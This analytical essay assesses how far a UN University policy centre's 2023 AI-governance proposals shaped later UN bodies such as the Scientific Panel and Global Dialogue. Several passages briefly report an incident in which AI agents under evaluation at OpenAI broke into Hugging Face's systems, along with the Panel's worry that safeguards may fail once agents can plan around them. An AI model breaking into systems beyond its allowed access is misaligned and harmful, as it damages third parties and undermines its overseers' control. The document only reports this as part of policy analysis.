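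### Can a non-binding body slow a race?

Hausenloy and Dennis write that "only binding oversight" can coordinate responsible progress, yet they recommend a UN role with no binding powers. They argue that the UN would be "buying time for technical regulatory capacity to grow". Binding rules need reliable tests, trained auditors and the consent of the United States, and none of these was in place in 2023. Without them, a regulator would have had nothing to enforce, and the countries that mattered might have stopped listening to it. Meanwhile, national governments could pass binding laws with the UN's guidance. In the long run, Hausenloy and Dennis envisage a framework that all 193 UN members sign, with strict safety requirements and audits.

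This is a good reason for the UN not to start as a regulator, but a poor answer to the race, because norms gain time only if they slow developers down, and the researchers' own theory implies that they won't. A company that follows a voluntary norm while its rivals ignore it is in the same position as one that slows down alone. So the plan depends on Washington and Beijing adopting binding rules, and the UN has less control over that than over any other part of the plan.

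Hausenloy and Dennis seem to have known that norms would not be enough. In October 2023 they and Andrea Miotti published *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposed a global moratorium that would make it illegal to train models above a set amount of computing power anywhere except in one secure facility. In their UN paper, Hausenloy and Dennis had considered much the same idea, modelled on CERN, and concluded that it would probably fail for practical and political reasons. The two papers are consistent if the UN paper describes what the UN could manage and *MAGIC* describes what they thought the danger required.

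### Critics of new institutions

Many such proposals already existed when the centre's papers appeared. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Much of the criticism that followed was about whether any single body could do the job.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI is too varied for one institution, because it affects weapons, medicine, trade and much else, and each field needs its own experts and group of countries. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge. It rejects the nuclear comparison because bombs need rare materials that inspectors can count, while most AI spreads easily and private companies build it. Nabil adds that rival governments agree on what nuclear proliferation is and that it is harmful,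 but have no such agreement on AI's long-term risks.

Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing bodies, with the OECD as a stopgap source of expertise, because a new institution might only add to the confusion. They emphasise politics, arguing that states see AI as a source of power over their competitors and so distrust one another's motives, and that existing institutions already suffer from overlapping mandates and too many members with conflicting aims. They also note that the well-known institutional models took a long time to mature. The IAEA dates from 1957 but gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the IPCC grew out of decades of scientific cooperation.

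These objections are strong against a world regulator, which neither of the centre's papers proposed. They are weaker against the building blocks, since governments could place many of those in existing organisations. The critics' alternative also has the same gap as the imaginary standard, because a loose network with nobody in charge is no more likely to catch the company that skips a test. The Carnegie Endowment offers one way around this. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded to fight money laundering, rates countries' rules, and banks reduce their business with countries on its blacklist. A similar rating for AI could put pressure on weak regulators without a treaty or inspectors. But rich countries would probably write the ratings and leave other countries out, which the centre's researchers wanted the UN to prevent.

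The UN's Scientific Panel has answered some of the doubts about scientific panels by showing that fast assessment is possible, as Fournier-Tombs and colleagues had hoped. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that a process like the IPCC's would produce reports that were already out of date when published. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. On 21 September it published a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

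But the brief came out as an "advance unedited version", according to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), whereas much of the IPCC's authority comes from slow, repeated review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* raises the related difficulty that a panel must be independent enough of governments to be credible while keeping enough of their support to be heard.

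### The 2023 premises in late 2026

Hausenloy and Dennis based their case on the claims that AI was advancing too fast for treaties, that nobody could test it properly, and that a few American companies dominated it.

The claim about speed has held up. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, said that AI's capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026) reports a similar warning that month from António Guterres, the Secretary-General. Hausenloy and Dennis's figure for the speed is less reliable. They wrote that models' capabilities grow 6 to 20 times a year, which they calculated by multiplying growth in the number of chips (2 to 5 times), the speed of chips (about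 1.4 to 2 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (2 times). This measures growth in what goes into training, and a model with ten times the input isn't ten times as capable in any sense that a regulator could use.

Their worry about testing now looks understated. They feared that evaluations would miss dangerous abilities, but in the Hugging Face incident the danger arose during an evaluation. The Scientific Panel found that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, and left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. So if norm-building was meant to allow time to develop better tests, the first three years did not produce any that regulators could rely on.

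The United States is only partly dominant in AI today. The researchers were inconsistent on this point, placing frontier development mostly in the United States in one passage and almost entirely in the United States and China in another. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) still describes computing power, data and talent as heavily concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. But Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led that category in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight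 Models?* (2026).

In the paper's boldest proposal, Hausenloy and Dennis wanted the AI Advisory Body to call for a halt to the open release of frontier models until the world had agreed on a system for taking measured risks. They reasoned that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and that users can strip out its safeguards. The concern is still sound. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training, yet the model still scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

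A halt would be much harder to arrange now. It would need China's agreement as well as America's, and it could not withdraw the models already in circulation. Many poorer countries would probably object too, because open models let them use advanced AI without a foreign company's permission. Hausenloy and Dennis wanted the UN to amplify those countries' voices, but the countries might well have rejected the halt if the UN had properly consulted them.

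## How far did the centre's work shape UN decisions on AI?

UNU-CPR had its clearest influence on UN thinking about AI in April 2023, when the Multilateralism Board delivered a report that the centre's staff had drafted. The evidence of later influence is weaker. One of the centre's researchers worked for the AI Advisory Body, and some ideas in the centre's 2023 papers resemble what governments later adopted, but many other people were proposing the same ideas.

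### A report the centre drafted

The Multilateralism Board grew out of *Our Common Agenda*. Guterres announced it in March 2022 and asked it for a report that member states could use before the Summit of the Future. It had 12 members, with Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Stefan Löfven, former leaders of Liberia and Sweden, as co-chairs.

The centre served as the Board's secretariat at the request of the Secretary-General's executive office. According to UNU-CPR's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), its staff did research, drafted the report and handled the logistics, working closely with that office. Passarelli led the secretariat with a colleague, Adam Day. The drafting matters most, because whoever writes a text has a large say in how it frames a problem and which options it includes. But the members, who had met hundreds of people over the year, had to agree to the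 report, and the published text doesn't separate their ideas from the staff's.

The Secretary-General's own proposals may also have shaped the Board's recommendations. The Board's terms of reference encouraged it to build on the proposals in his report *Our Common Agenda*, and UNU-CPR's *BIG IDEAS Series* states that the centre had supported that agenda "from the outset". This may partly explain any match between the Board's recommendations and his later policies.

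### What the Board asked for on AI

*A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), the report of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, discusses AI mainly in the third recommendation of "Shift Six", its chapter on emerging risks. The Board warned that the unregulated growth of AI posed "massive – even existential – risks". It complained that national and regional rules were fragmented, that poorer countries had little say in them, and that international bodies were far behind companies.

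The Board wanted the Summit of the Future to agree on a timeline for developing a "global architecture" for AI. The UN would bring governments, companies and civil society together in a series of dialogues, and the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, then only a proposal, could report regularly on the technology. The aim was to produce definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global risks. The Board said the work could be linked to a fund for research and preparedness on existential risks, but it did not specify an amount or name any donors.

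This request was cautious, since governments could have met it by agreeing on dates without deciding what the architecture would contain. The Board was bolder about weapons. It suggested a deadline for draft rules on autonomous weapons, after which the General Assembly would take over the issue, and asked states to consider a global ban on nuclear launches without human control.

The dialogues were to take place under a new Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization, which the Board described in a separate chapter on digital governance. The Commission might have four tasks:

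- protecting human rights in the digital age;
- the governance of data;
- spreading digital technology fairly and sustainably, including internet access for everyone;
- publishing regular assessments of what is known about digital development and its harms.

None of the four mentions AI by name. For the assessments, the Board pointed to the IPCC and argued that nobody was doing similar work on digital harms. Companies and civil society would take part alongside states. The Board denied that it was adding an institution to a "cluttered landscape", arguing that the Commission would build on existing bodies and might absorb the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy. It asked states to use the Global Digital Compact to set up a task force to write the Commission's terms of reference by 2025.

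The centre then promoted the report through a follow-up project, the "Breakthrough" initiative. It planned to help governments, especially those of low- and middle-income countries, prepare for the Summit negotiations, and to recruit well-known supporters. UNU-CPR lists 16 publications from the project. Eight are about data and only three are about AI.

One of the project's aims was to prioritise recommendations "where uptake is most likely". This is sensible for a campaign, but it makes the campaign's effect hard to measure. If the centre chose ideas that governments already liked, those ideas might have succeeded without its support.

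### Links to the AI Advisory Body

The centre held its workshop on AI governance in July 2023, a month before the UN announced the AI Advisory Body. In the paper by Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, UNU-CPR thanked people who were well placed to use it, including Amandeep Gill (the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy), another official from his office and two from the Secretary-General's executive office. Gill's office also ran the web page on which the UN presented the AI Advisory Body. But the paper lists workshop participants and reviewers together, so we can't tell whether Gill attended, commented on a draft or did both. The list is good evidence that the centre could reach the right officials, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds.

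Fournier-Tombs's job as the AI Advisory Body's research lead is a closer connection, but she did not credit the centre's papers in her own history of the Scientific Panel. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (IPI Global Observatory, 2025), she traced the Panel to the AI Advisory Body, then to the Compact, and finally to negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The centre's summary of the same title also credits "years of groundwork" by the AI Advisory Body. A short article can't mention everything, but think tanks usually advertise their successes, and this would have been a natural place for the centre to claim one.

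The AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for the data used in AI, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage.

Several of these match the building blocks that Fournier-Tombs and colleagues had described a year earlier, including the scientists, the regular assessments, the help for poorer countries and the secretariat. The AI Advisory Body left out the blocks that would have given the system authority: the framework convention, the voting assembly and the governing council. This was closer to the advice of Hausenloy and Dennis, who thought the UN should start with a panel and build agreement. But a committee of people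 from rival countries and companies would probably have chosen the least controversial options even if its members had read neither paper.

### What governments adopted

According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the Secretary-General proposed the Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, so the idea predates the Multilateralism Board. Member states adopted the Compact in September 2024, the same month as the AI Advisory Body's final report, so the negotiators must have relied mostly on earlier versions of the body's ideas. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China* reports that Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the result, and describes the Compact's commitment to human rights law as a victory for Western governments.

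On AI, the Compact committed states to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The states needed another 11 months to agree on the details, which Fournier-Tombs called an "arduous process". The General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 by consensus in August 2025.

The resolution gave both bodies modest powers. The Panel reviews existing research and doesn't tell governments what to do. Its 40 members, who include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian, serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Global Dialogue's mandate, which is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The Multilateralism Board had wanted its dialogues to produce definitions and standards, but the quoted mandate includes neither.

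### Who else had the same ideas

Few of these ideas were unique to the centre. A 2018 essay on its platform called for an intergovernmental panel on AI, but Canada and France announced plans for an international panel that December. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues described their paper as "an effort to consolidate" existing questions and noted that others had already suggested assessments like the IPCC's.

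Other organisations were pressing the UN during the negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed UN scientific reports with close involvement from member states, and a separate body outside the UN to assess the risks of advanced AI every year. In May 2025, while governments were working out how the Panel would operate, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) set out a detailed design in which an advisory council would approve each report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

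Others also supported a treaty with later protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposed one to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and settle how to make the most important decisions. The Council of Europe opened its own framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, outside the UN.

| Proposal | Who made it | Result at the UN | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
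| Global Commission on digitalisation | Multilateralism Board | Dropped | The Internet Governance Forum became permanent, and AI got its own dialogue |
| Framework convention | Fournier-Tombs and colleagues | Dropped | States adopted a non-binding compact |
| Regular scientific assessments | Multilateralism Board and both 2023 papers | Adopted | The Scientific Panel reports every year |
| Dialogues with companies and civil society | Multilateralism Board | Altered | The Global Dialogue shares experience but has no task of writing standards |
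| Help for countries lacking skills and equipment | Fournier-Tombs and colleagues | Altered | More than 20 countries have nominated training centres; a $3 billion fund is still a proposal |
| Fund for research on existential risk | Multilateralism Board | Dropped | The proposed $3 billion fund has a different purpose |
| Guidelines for national sanctions | Hausenloy and Dennis | Dropped | Penalties remain a matter for national law |

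The Multilateralism Board suggested a fund for research on catastrophic dangers. The fund now under discussion would instead help developing countries use AI, an idea that comes from the AI Advisory Body's report.

Governments accepted the proposals that gave them information, meetings or help, and dropped those that would have bound them. They would probably have done so whoever had made the proposals, so the pattern is weak evidence of the centre's influence. The Scientific Panel would very likely exist today if the centre had never written about AI. The centre made more difference to the Multilateralism Board's report, because the centre's staff wrote the text, but governments dropped most of the report's proposals on AI and digital governance.

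### Advice to the Scientific Panel

Since 2025 the centre's researchers have mostly commented on institutions that already exist. Fournier-Tombs's article appeared three weeks after the General Assembly created the Panel. She argued that it needed a method it could repeat each year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether AI policies were reducing risk. She described four ways in which the UN already monitors other dangers:

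- Global assessment: the UN collects and analyses evidence for the whole world, as the IPCC does for climate change.
- Country assessment: the UN judges the risk in each country, as it does with famine, where a bad enough score can trigger aid.
- National self-assessment: governments judge their own risks and report to the UN, as they do on epidemics.
- Open data: the UN collects the figures, and each country draws its own conclusions.

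She expected the Panel to begin with a global assessment and add the country-level work later. Existing observatories at the OECD and UNESCO could do some of the monitoring.

The Panel did begin that way. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reviews worldwide evidence in seven areas, from the economy to child safety. But the Panel may not have been following her advice, because it first met in March 2026 and had to report by July, which left no time to study countries one by one.

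Her point about repeatable measurements remains useful. The Panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Scientists can update both figures each year, but the figures measure the concentration of computing power and the ability of AI, not harm. The Panel says in its summary that sexual deepfakes are circulating "more frequently", which is too vague to show next year whether a new law has worked.

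The Panel's findings also raise a problem for national self-assessment. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to evaluate the most capable models. If the UN asked them to report on the risks, many would have to repeat what AI companies told them. Having an outside observatory assess countries looks more practical for now, though it costs the UN more.

Fournier-Tombs's assumption that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk is doubtful. It holds for biased hiring software, which can only harm people where employers use it, but cyberattacks and forged videos can come from abroad. Pauwels had warned in 2019 that countries without advanced technology could be the first targets.

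### Comments on the Global Dialogue

For the first Global Dialogue, the centre published a conversation between UNU's Rector, Marwala, and the meeting's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. According to UNU-CPR's *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they discussed building skills, coordinating the UN's work on AI and the danger that poorer countries would fall further behind. The centre's website dates the piece to 7 July 2026, the second and last day of the meeting. The co-chairs may have learned something from the discussion, but it was published too late to influence the agenda. The piece is evidence of the centre's good contacts and a useful introduction for outsiders.

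More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the meeting, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), and the Panel presented its report on the first morning. The preparations also reached beyond the usual Western participants. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

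Governments differed on the role of human rights in AI governance. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted it to rest on human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's statements. A representative of Uruguay spoke for the bloc, even though Uruguay stressed human rights when it spoke in its own name. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access to AI is the one theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments.

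The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation identifies the protection of children as a prominent theme and expects the next co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Governments will still be looking for topics on which they agree when the second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, four years after the Multilateralism Board called for dialogues that would lead to shared standards.

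### The 2027 review

The centre's latest attempt to influence a UN decision concerns the review of the Global Digital Compact. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) argues that the choice of what to review may matter more than the review itself. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's paragraphs, while a broad one would also examine the arrangements forming around it, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in July 2026, and Pax Silica, a US-led effort to coordinate the supply of materials for AI chips.

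Each of these groups chooses its own members. A country with minerals, money or a large market can bargain for a place, but one with none of them has to accept the terms on offer, including technical standards that others wrote to suit themselves. The UN lets every state take part, so Schoemaker thinks a narrow review would hurt the weakest countries most.

He recommends that the UN agree on a common purpose for its digital bodies, pay for poorer countries to take part in negotiations, assess the quality and origin of the data behind AI, have governments review one another's policies, and help separate systems of rules work together. For the policy reviews, he cites the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine each other's human rights records. That process can't force a government to change, but it makes officials explain themselves in public.

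The case for funding delegations is the strongest of the five. Developing countries often lack travel money and specialists who can follow technical talks for months. Invitations are less often the problem, since the first Dialogue drew many suggestions from Africa and Asia. Schoemaker's list of bodies that could help includes UNU institutes in Macau and Bologna, so his employer would benefit from some of this spending.

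He overstates what a broad review could do. He calls it the one place where everyone affected could judge these arrangements by the same expectations, but the Global Dialogue is also open to all states and can compare different approaches to AI. Neither the review nor the Dialogue can make China's organisation or the American-led group admit a country or change a standard. A broad review would give weaker countries a public hearing, but they would still need something to bargain with.

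The article also departs from the centre's 2023 plans for a global architecture. Schoemaker now recommends work on "interoperability rather than architecture" and writes that nobody is asking for a new institution to connect the others. This advice fits what governments have been willing to accept since 2023, and it suggests that UN decisions have shaped the centre's proposals at least as much as the reverse.

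The timetable leaves some time for Schoemaker's argument to have an effect. According to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, the President of the General Assembly appoints the diplomats who will run the consultations during the session that began in September 2026, and the high-level review follows in the next session. But Schoemaker fears that the scope may already be settled when a new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027.
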